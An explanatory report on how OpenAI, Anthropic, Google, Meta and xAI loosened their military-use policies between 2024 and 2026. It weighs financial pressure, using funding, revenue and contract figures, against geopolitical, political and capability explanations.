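# Financial Pressure and AI Companies' Policies on Military Use

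## What a military-use policy is and who can change it

An AI company's military-use policy limits what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with its models. These are mostly large language models, the programs behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They read and write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Their makers are private American companies, most of which banned or heavily restricted military uses until 2024. By the end of 2026, most were selling to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025), usually under contracts that allow any lawful use.

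The companies were raising and spending enormous sums over the same years. It is hard to judge how far the money explains the change, or what could have held a company to its earlier rules. Answering either question requires knowing where each limit was written down, because a company can keep a rule in one document and waive it in another.

### Where a limit can sit

The loosest limits are published principles, such as those OpenAI issued in July 2026 for its government work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company held listening sessions for staff while drawing them up and that an outside national security expert, David Kris, helped run the process. OpenAI alone can change the principles, and nobody outside the company has the job of enforcing them. In the *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI compares their application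 to common law, with decisions on particular deals building up into precedent. It promises to share that precedent within the company, as far as law and security allow, and to communicate any resulting changes "directly", but doesn't specify to whom. Outsiders can therefore read the principles but have no promise of seeing the decisions that would give meaning to a phrase like "appropriate human judgment".

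A usage policy is the set of rules a company publishes on what customers may do with its models, and the company can normally change it alone. Anthropic revises its policy every year and gives some notice, about a month in its *Usage Policy update* (2025) and five weeks in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Outsiders can see these changes because Anthropic links the current text to the previous one, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a changelog going back to 2021. However, OpenAI's changelog entry for 10 January 2024 lists only clearer wording and more specific guidance, although that rewrite also dropped the company's ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*.

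The company also enforces its own usage policy. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a Safeguards Team monitors for violations and may warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. But a government customer may have different rules from the published ones. Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The version of the policy that took effect in June 2024 already included this exception. OpenAI forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval", and grants exceptions to other rules case by case. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 2025 had the same approval requirement for national security and intelligence but did not mention law enforcement.

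A contract with a customer is harder to change because both sides have to agree. It is also harder for outsiders to see, since they usually learn only what one of the parties publishes. For example, OpenAI quoted several clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and, three days after the deal, added newly negotiated language on domestic surveillance. Either party can enforce a contract, at least in principle. OpenAI named termination as its remedy if the government broke the terms. Bargaining power also matters a good deal. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" and drop two restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon announced a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Anthropic responded to the announcement on 27 February.

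A company also limits use technically through its safety stack, which consists of model training, filters, classifiers (smaller programs that flag or block certain requests) and monitoring. Whoever operates the stack can change it at any time without outsiders knowing. It is also the only one of these limits that acts before the use takes place. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its stack under the Pentagon deal because the models run in a cloud it can update, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). It added that other companies had weakened their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, but it made this claim about competitors while defending its own deal. Companies do adjust their stacks for particular customers. For example, Anthropic runs programmes through which vetted users in cyber security and the life sciences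 can apply for looser safeguards.

### How far a use is from force

"Military use" includes a lot of paperwork, such as drafting, summarising and procurement, that is far removed from violence. In early 2024 The Intercept found signs that US personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for this work. Cyber defence is closer to violence. OpenAI told The Intercept that it wanted to build security tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and by July 2026 it had cyber defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan and several European countries, among others. Defending a network is close to attacking one, and OpenAI declines to draw its line between the two because, it says, the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on purpose and context.

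Intelligence analysis comes next. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic described exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence work, such as finding covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Planning is closer still to the use of force and can extend to target selection, which means choosing which sites to strike, in what order and with what weapon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

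Amodei distinguished fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets themselves, from the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, which he called vital to the defence of democracy. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered their reliability and oversight inadequate as of February 2026, and he allowed that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

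Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, does not accept that the distance counts for much. She told The Intercept that it is disingenuous to work on warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, because the command systems around a weapon are part of it. Her objection is strongest for uses in the middle of the range, such as intelligence summaries. A summary may end up in a briefing nobody acts on, or it may be the reason a missile hits one building rather than another, and the company that supplied the model often can't tell which.

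### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

OpenAI's contract cites the Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but designers must leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that this phrase, long central to the US position in talks at the United Nations, was unchanged from the 2012 directive.

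In practice, the directive adds requirements for testing and approval. Engineers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Lawyers must review it. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The semi-autonomous category is broad, because the software may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and help prioritise them, as long as the operator decides which to engage. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

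The directive does not cover cyber weapons or any system that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover a chatbot used by an analyst. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objected that the directive binds only the Pentagon and not the CIA, despite the agency's active role in armed drone operations abroad. Because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

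### How models reach the military

Much of this work takes place on classified networks, which are government computer networks that carry secret information and are separate from the public internet. They are open only to people with security clearances, and they run only software the government has approved. To offer its model there, an AI company needs approved servers. To know how people are using the model, it also needs cleared staff or monitoring tools that the customer will accept. OpenAI concedes that some of its work will be in settings "where our visibility may appropriately be limited".

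AI companies usually reach military and intelligence customers through a company that already has the necessary approvals. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, was the first industrial partner to bring Claude into classified environments. Amazon offers Claude in cloud marketplaces that meet government security standards. Microsoft, a large defence contractor and an early investor in OpenAI, resells OpenAI's software. AI companies have also built versions of their products for these customers. Anthropic made one called ClaudeGov for the intelligence community, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, and the service holds a federal security authorisation for sensitive government work.

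When the military buys access to a model through a reseller, the developer's contract is with the reseller, which has a separate contract with the military. On paper, the developer's rules still apply to the end user. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to people who use products built on Claude. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. But when the Pentagon's agreement is with the reseller, the developer's most direct remedy is also against the reseller, and cutting off a partner with many other customers is a much bigger step than suspending one account.

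### One request, four answers

Suppose an analyst at a US military command has reports on forty sites and asks a model to rank them as possible targets. A planner will read the list, and a commander will decide what, if anything, to strike.

Under OpenAI's published principles, targeting is "not categorically disallowed", but systems that automate substantial parts of it require heightened scrutiny. Reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. A single ranked list of targets might pass review more easily than a service that produces hundreds of lists a day, because OpenAI also wants human judgment to be real and warns that people checking a machine's output may defer to it or lack the time to check it.

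Under the general usage policies, the answer is no, or close to it. Anthropic forbids customers from developing or operating software for weapons functions "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and lists battlefield management among the kinds of tracking it prohibits. An ordinary customer would be unwise to rely on the argument that a ranked list is analysis and not weapons software. OpenAI prohibits weapons use and, separately, any national security purpose it has not approved.

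The contracts are far more permissive. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", with limits on directing autonomous weapons and on taking over decisions that require human approval. Here a commander makes the decision, so the request seems to fall within the terms. Amodei says Anthropic's Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the request is probably neither. Both companies' usage policies allow special terms for governments, so the contract determines what this customer may do.

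The safety stack might still stop the analyst. A model trained to refuse help with violence may decline, or a classifier may block the reply, but a version that the company has adjusted for government work may answer at once. The software also has only the text of the request, which usually doesn't show whether the list is for an exercise or a strike tonight, or whether anyone will read it carefully before acting on it.

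If the ranking instead went straight to armed drones that attacked the sites in order, with no commander involved, Anthropic's red line, a use it will not permit whatever the customer offers, would rule this out. OpenAI's principles would also prohibit it, unless people had set and approved the conditions of the attack beforehand. OpenAI's contract is less clear, because its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 refers to appropriate human judgment instead.

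### Policy changes, 2018–2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09 |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI drops "military and warfare" from its banned uses |
| 6 June 2024 | A version of Anthropic's usage policy with a government exception takes effect |
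| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US national security agencies and contractors |
| February 2025 | Google removes its weapons and surveillance pledge |
| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic's revised usage policy takes effect, with a new section on cyber attacks |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI adopts a single set of usage policies for all its products |
| 26 February 2026 | Anthropic publicly refuses "any lawful use" terms |
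| 27 February 2026 | The Pentagon announces a supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to classified deployment for "all lawful purposes" |
| 2 March 2026 | OpenAI publishes added contract language on domestic surveillance |
| 8 July 2026 | OpenAI publishes its national security principles |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic's current usage policy takes effect |
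| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI's current usage policies take effect, incorporating its national security principles |

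## What financial pressure means and how to tell whether it changed a policy

Almost every policy change since January 2024 came within a few months of some AI company's funding round. That is weak evidence that money caused the changes, because the companies raised money so often that nearly any date would fall near a round. A more useful test is to ask what a company would have done without the money at stake. It might have admitted military customers anyway, but a year later, or only for paperwork and cyber defence. In that case, money would explain when the policy changed or how far it went, but not why the company decided to admit military customers at all.

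### Five kinds of pressure

A company needs capital when it spends more than its customers pay it and has to get the rest from investors or lenders. If that need drove a policy change, the change should come before or during a funding round and should suit the people providing the money. A company with plenty of cash should be slower to make the same change. The need for capital is connected to military work indirectly, through investors' preferences. A fund may want to know that no large market is closed to a company it is about to back, although some funds avoid weapons and would prefer a ban on military use.

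The pursuit of revenue is simpler, since the company just wants the customer's payments. If revenue drove a policy change, the change should come after a buyer with a budget appears, and it should go about as far as the sale requires. Anthropic's June 2024 government exception fits this pattern because it covered only selected agencies. But a cautious company that believed in helping those agencies could have written the same exception.

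Fear of falling behind rivals can lead a company to change its policy even when the military deal loses money. Executives may worry that a competitor will become the military's standard supplier or use the income to build a better model. If this fear drove the changes, we would expect companies to make them at around the same time, with later ones copying the first one's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025, which seems to fit the expected timing, but they could also have been reacting separately to the same events. Executives also argue that refusing is pointless because a rival will supply the military anyway, but that is partly an ethical claim.

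Investors' expectations before a share sale can put pressure on a company even when it has years of cash, because it still cares about its share price. In the year or so before a listing, it has reason to settle anything that makes its future sales look uncertain, such as a dispute with a government. PitchBook (2026) dates OpenAI's filing for a share sale to 8 June 2026, and OpenAI published its national security principles a month later. The timing is consistent with investor pressure, but the principles may also have been part of OpenAI's effort to explain the contentious contract it signed in February. Investor pressure could also lead to tighter rules if investors fear a scandal.

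Finally, a customer may threaten to punish refusal. The threat works only if the customer has power over some other part of the company's business, so the contract in dispute can be small. A policy changed under threat should change abruptly, near a deadline, and in wording the customer drafted, and that wording should appear in the contract before it appears in any published policy. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is evidence that this pressure exists, but not that it changed the company's policy. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" on the day the Pentagon announced the designation, when it could see what had happened to Anthropic after it refused.

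### What the companies earn, spend and owe

The four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025 were in very different financial positions. These differences help in judging whether financial pressure changed a policy, because such pressure cannot explain the actions of a company that was not under it.

OpenAI has the largest losses. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing. Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, while the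 adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI was losing more in total but less per dollar of revenue.

OpenAI covers its losses with outside funding. Your AI Reference (2026), a small industry news site, reports that OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that arrived in cash, it would pay for somewhat less than three years of losses at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's future computing costs are less certain. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a lower target of about $600 billion of computing by 2030.

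Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to publish them before selling shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses were $17.5 billion. That left an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the price of computing it buys at short notice. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's day-to-day business brought in $3.93 billion more cash than it used in the first half of the year.

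The headline loss is much larger but is a weaker sign of financial pressure. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge on financing agreements, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge took no cash out of the company and arose because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) worth more.

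Anthropic's main financial exposure is its spending commitments. The amended filing listed $895.4 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully counted seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the filing, and Anthropic must pay for 70% of that capacity whether or not it uses it. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that it then raised a record $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic can cover the commitments due within twelve months at least twice over. Its ability to pay for the later ones depends on continued growth, which slowed from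 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so part of Anthropic's lead comes from this difference in accounting.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, no longer publishes separate accounts, because Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier, and capital spending of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Grok is only part of this. The division also leases computing to other companies and owns the coding tool Cursor, as Gerut noted in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*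 (2026). One of its tenants is Anthropic, which Your AI Reference says agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis until 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own share sale in June.

Google is an exception because a shortage of cash does not explain why it dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge. It did not need outside capital to keep competing in AI. Its parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $403 billion and net income of about $132 billion for 2025, and put about $91 billion into capital spending, much of it for AI.

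### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, for various kinds of military work. According to GovCon Wire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*, the Pentagon wanted broader experience with the best commercial models and wanted the companies to learn what national security agencies need.

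A contract ceiling is the most that a contract can pay, and the Pentagon may spend far less. OpenAI's award had appeared a month earlier in the Pentagon's daily list of contracts, which showed that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts, so each company could expect at most about $100 million a year.

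The table is based on the generous assumption that the Pentagon spends the full $200 million in a single year. Anthropic's revenue is the annualised figure (recent sales scaled up to a year) of $4 billion for July 2025, from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. xAI's is its quarterly revenue of $813 million multiplied by four.

| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share of revenue | Time the company takes to spend $200 million |
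|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion (2025) | 1.5% | Two days, at its 2025 costs |
| Anthropic | $4 billion (July 2025, annualised) | 5% | One day, at its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Google | $403 billion (Alphabet, 2025) | 0.05% | Under a day, at Alphabet's 2025 capital spending |
| xAI | $3.3 billion (third quarter of 2025, annualised) | 6% | Just over a day, at SpaceX's AI capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 |

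If the money came evenly over two years, the shares would halve. They also shrank quickly as the companies grew. By the third quarter of 2026, the full ceiling was worth about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue and 0.4% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026. Spread evenly, the Pentagon award was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic added that much annualised revenue roughly every four days over that period.

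### Could so small a sum have changed a policy?

The award was surely too small to have changed Google's policy, if it is the only money in question. OpenAI had dropped its ban eighteen months before the awards, and Anthropic had written its exception thirteen months before, so the awards could have influenced those decisions only if the companies were already hoping for them.

But the size of a revenue stream is a poor guide to whether a company will change a policy to get it. Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and promised to use it only as a last resort. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the company said its advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September, which was roughly $50 billion, and is similar to the share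 that the Pentagon contract's ceiling represented in 2025. OpenAI presumably expects advertising to grow far beyond 2%. The companies may have expected the same of defence, so their expectations matter more than the size of the first contract.

It also matters when they formed those expectations. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, and it had written its government exception a year earlier, when a defence business of a few hundred million dollars a year would have looked large. In January 2024 The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's new wording could open up the "lucrative market of defense tech". This was a journalist's reading and doesn't show what OpenAI's executives were thinking, but it suggests that the prospect was obvious.

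Later Pentagon contracts would have to bring OpenAI $2.5 billion a year to make up 5% of its current annualised revenue. In August 2025 the US Army signed one of its largest software deals ever, an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, or an average of at most $1 billion a year. OpenAI would need two and a half times that. The Pentagon can afford it, with a budget of around $1 trillion a year, but the hope of large contracts explains a small company's decision in 2024 much better than a large company's decision in 2026.

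The rest of the federal government is also a customer. In the statement announcing its Pentagon award, xAI also said that every federal agency could buy its products, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) noted. Over the next few months, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing office, announced a series of deals in which all four companies agreed to supply their chatbots for a dollar or less per agency. The companies gave up revenue that year to establish themselves with a customer that changes suppliers slowly, and each could see the others doing the same. A ban on military use would have been awkward in those negotiations, though civilian agencies had no direct use for its removal.

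Defence contractors may matter more than either. Aircraft makers, cloud providers and consultancies all do military work alongside other business, and a company that can't use Claude on a Pentagon project may prefer not to run two systems. By mid-2026 Anthropic had 11,900 business customers that each paid it more than $100,000 a year. The number that hold military contracts is not public, and SpaceX's filing does not break down its AI customers by industry. The effect exists, because a supply-chain risk designation works through contractors, but without those numbers its size is a guess. Anthropic estimated in court that its designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. It had reason to give a high figure, but even a small fraction of that would exceed the contract.

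Political goodwill is the hardest of these to value. Federal officials influence chip exports, power connections and permits for data centres, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could lose more from a few months' delay than it would earn from the July 2025 award. Goodwill is also hard to test as an explanation, because a company might relax a rule to win favour or keep one because it thinks it has enough. A serious claim that goodwill caused a change should rest on a record of an executive weighing a military policy against a particular federal decision. No such record has come to light for the changes of 2024 and 2025.

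The arithmetic therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that a company gave up its principles for one $200 million contract. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that companies changed their rules to keep the chance to sell to a powerful customer and to everyone who supplies that customer.

### Explanations other than money

Google cited competition with China when it removed its pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote of a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, as Nusca reported in *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’* (2025). Someone who believes this and someone who wants Pentagon revenue will recommend the same policy on military sales, but they will disagree when opposing China costs the company money. In his February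 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the maximum value of its Pentagon award. He had a reason to look patriotic, because the Pentagon was threatening his company at the time, but lost revenue is the right kind of evidence. Accounts from the other three companies of sales they refused for the same reason would make a useful comparison.

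The war in Ukraine gave many people in the technology industry a reason to think better of weapons, but its timing doesn't fit the policy changes well. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and OpenAI kept its ban for almost two more years. Opinions can change slowly, though, and the war probably did affect where executives thought the limits should lie. Amodei, for example, has defended the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. But if the war were the main cause, the companies would probably have helped Ukraine or its allies first, perhaps at a loss, and only later sought contracts in Washington.

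A change of administration cannot explain the first two openings, because OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their policies while Joe Biden was president. It is a better explanation for Google, which dropped its pledge about two weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended the inauguration, and Nusca pointed out that Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety by the time Google dropped the pledge. The new administration also explains a good deal about terms, since Trump's Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" in February 2026. Politics and financial pressure are hard to separate here, because an administration can make it expensive for companies to ignore its preferences. A company that changed its policy before anyone threatened it was more likely to be following the political mood, or its own wishes, than avoiding a penalty.

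Companies may have changed their policies because their models had become good enough to be useful to the military. A chatbot that invents facts is of little use to an intelligence analyst, and the Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI only in August 2023, five months before OpenAI changed its wording. If growing competence drove the policies, companies should have allowed the most reliable uses first and held back where their models still failed. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which was mainly about reliability, fits this pattern. However, a better model is also worth more to the military, so the policies would have changed on much the same dates if revenue had driven them. Internal test results would help to separate the two explanations, because competence would be a poor explanation if a company allowed a use after its own engineers had found the model unfit for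 it.

Executives may also have meant what they said about arming democracies. Sincere belief should lead a company to do some military work that pays badly and to refuse some that pays well. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is the best example of a company turning down work that pays well. Most of the five pressures favored accepting the work. A large customer was threatening Anthropic, at least one rival was ready to take the work, and the company was within a year of selling shares to the public. Money still matters in this case, though. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier and could afford a fight, and a reputation for keeping its word may be worth something to a company that sells to cautious businesses.

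Belief and financial interest can also reinforce each other. An executive who stands to gain from defence work will find the arguments for it easier to accept, so even honest public statements are weak evidence of why a policy changed. Private documents written before the decision would be much stronger evidence, particularly drafts that show which uses a company considered allowing and how much it expected each to earn. It would also help to see what a company does after the pressure eases. If it loosened a rule because it needed capital and has since become rich, it has one less reason to keep the rule loose.

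### What the companies have said about money

Executives rarely name money as a reason for a military policy. The closest a formal document comes is Anthropic's S-1, which warned investors that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra contractual protection, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Companies word such warnings broadly because investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, and The News International noted in *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) that they are common, especially among government contractors. The passage still shows that Anthropic's management saw the refusal as a commercial risk well beyond the contract itself. It does not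 show that investors wanted the company to give in, and they put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion three months after the refusal.

The share sale may have affected Anthropic's tone more than its limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined the filing at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The warning, in a document that lawyers checked, shows a fear of losing ground, but it concerns research and does not directly address military use.

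The most candid testimony about financial pressure concerns investors. On 21 July 2025, a week after the Pentagon announced its awards, WIRED reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. In 2024, according to CNBC, it had ruled out taking money from Saudi Arabia. Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more was available in the region and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

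Competition was also a factor. Anthropic had wanted all AI companies to keep their largest data centres out of the Gulf. Amodei wrote that it had failed to achieve this and that holding back alone now put it at a disadvantage. He proposed to offset some of that disadvantage by accepting purely financial investments from the Gulf, which he thought less dangerous than putting data centres there.

The memo is direct evidence that the need for capital and the fear of rivals changed a position at Anthropic, in the words of the person who made the decision. That position concerned who may invest in the company and share in its profits. Anthropic had decided separately what soldiers and spies may do with Claude, in its government exception thirteen months earlier, so the memo isn't evidence of why it made that exception. Seven months after the memo, Anthropic refused the Pentagon, although a company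 that gives up one principle for capital might be expected to give up others under similar pressure. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was among the lead investors in the $30 billion round that Anthropic had closed two weeks before the refusal, and Gulf money may have made the refusal easier to afford.

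## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta opened their policies to defence work, 2024–2025

OpenAI narrowed its ban on military work in January 2024. Anthropic and Meta kept their bans but exempted selected customers. Anthropic began exempting government agencies in June 2024, and Meta did the same in November for US national security agencies and their contractors.

A narrower ban applies to everyone, and anyone with a copy of the old text can see what was removed. An exemption instead leaves the published rules almost unchanged and puts the actual terms in contracts that outsiders rarely read. Klyman (2024) warned of this in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a comparison of thirty AI developers' rules, two months before Anthropic announced its exceptions. Klyman wrote that a weapons maker might negotiate a permissive contract while regulators and the public continued to believe that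 the published policy set out all the terms.

### OpenAI narrows its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policies kept the ban on weapons but dropped the word "military". They told people not to use the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

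Read literally, OpenAI's old wording barred use by soldiers as well as work on weapons. A navy payroll clerk who asked ChatGPT for help was arguably violating it, although one could argue that payroll fell outside the ban because it carries no high risk of physical harm. The new wording clearly permits the clerk's use, along with a good deal of work much closer to combat.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. One was that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary people were now building their own chatbots with its tools, spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept. That explains why the policy became shorter, but not why OpenAI kept weapons on the list of examples and removed warfare.

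The second reason was cyber security. OpenAI told the business technology site Verdict that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. It said the old policy had left unclear whether such work was banned as "military". The description matches DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest launched in August 2023 for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied models.

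OpenAI's explanation has some merit. The old text was ambiguous, and it would be strange for a safety policy to forbid defending hospital software from hackers. But OpenAI was "already" doing the work, so the ban had not stopped it. The company could also have kept the ban and added an exception for cyber defence. Instead it deleted the ban, which allowed far more than the DARPA project needed. Either OpenAI had other military customers in mind or it did not much care how much more the change allowed.

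The ban may have had little effect even before OpenAI rewrote its policy. In 2023 The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and the company would not say. After the rewrite, Felix would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. He did say that nobody, "including the military", could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property, all of which armed forces commonly do.

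Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy had excluded warfare outright, while the new one emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Since much of warfare is lawful, a legal test permits most of it. Her underlying concern was that language models invent facts and reproduce biases, and she expected military operations that relied on them to kill more civilians. She and OpenAI researchers had flagged the risk of military use in a paper they co-wrote in 2022, so the company almost certainly knew the argument.

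Khlaaf's point about legality applies only loosely to the January 2024 text, which still banned even lawful weapons. It closely fits OpenAI's February 2026 contract, which uses the phrase "all lawful purposes".

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who doubts that one can work on warfighting systems without working on weapons, said the narrower policy seemed to evade the question of military contracting altogether by concentrating on weapons. OpenAI could support the infrastructure of military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. Her criticism was close to a prediction, which can be checked against the company's later deals.

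### What the new wording still forbade

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, sensors and weapons, as well as Lattice, the software that connects them. The companies planned to combine OpenAI's models with Lattice to improve how US and allied forces detect, assess and respond to "potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that OpenAI would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push into defence so far.

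The old policy would have forbidden the partnership on any reading, but it is less clear whether the new one did. Responding to a hostile drone usually means jamming it or shooting it down, and the equipment that does so is a weapon in the ordinary sense. A drone is also property, and Felix had said eleven months earlier that the military could not use OpenAI's technology to destroy property. The partnership fits the policy only if the ban was about harm to people and so did not cover a system that protects soldiers from uncrewed aircraft.

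That is a reasonable place to draw a line, but it wasn't in the policy, and it may not hold. Although the partnership was about drones, Anduril's announcement also listed crewed aircraft among the threats that US forces face. Software that assesses incoming drones could probably be trained to assess incoming helicopters, and the reading that made the deal acceptable would then no longer apply.

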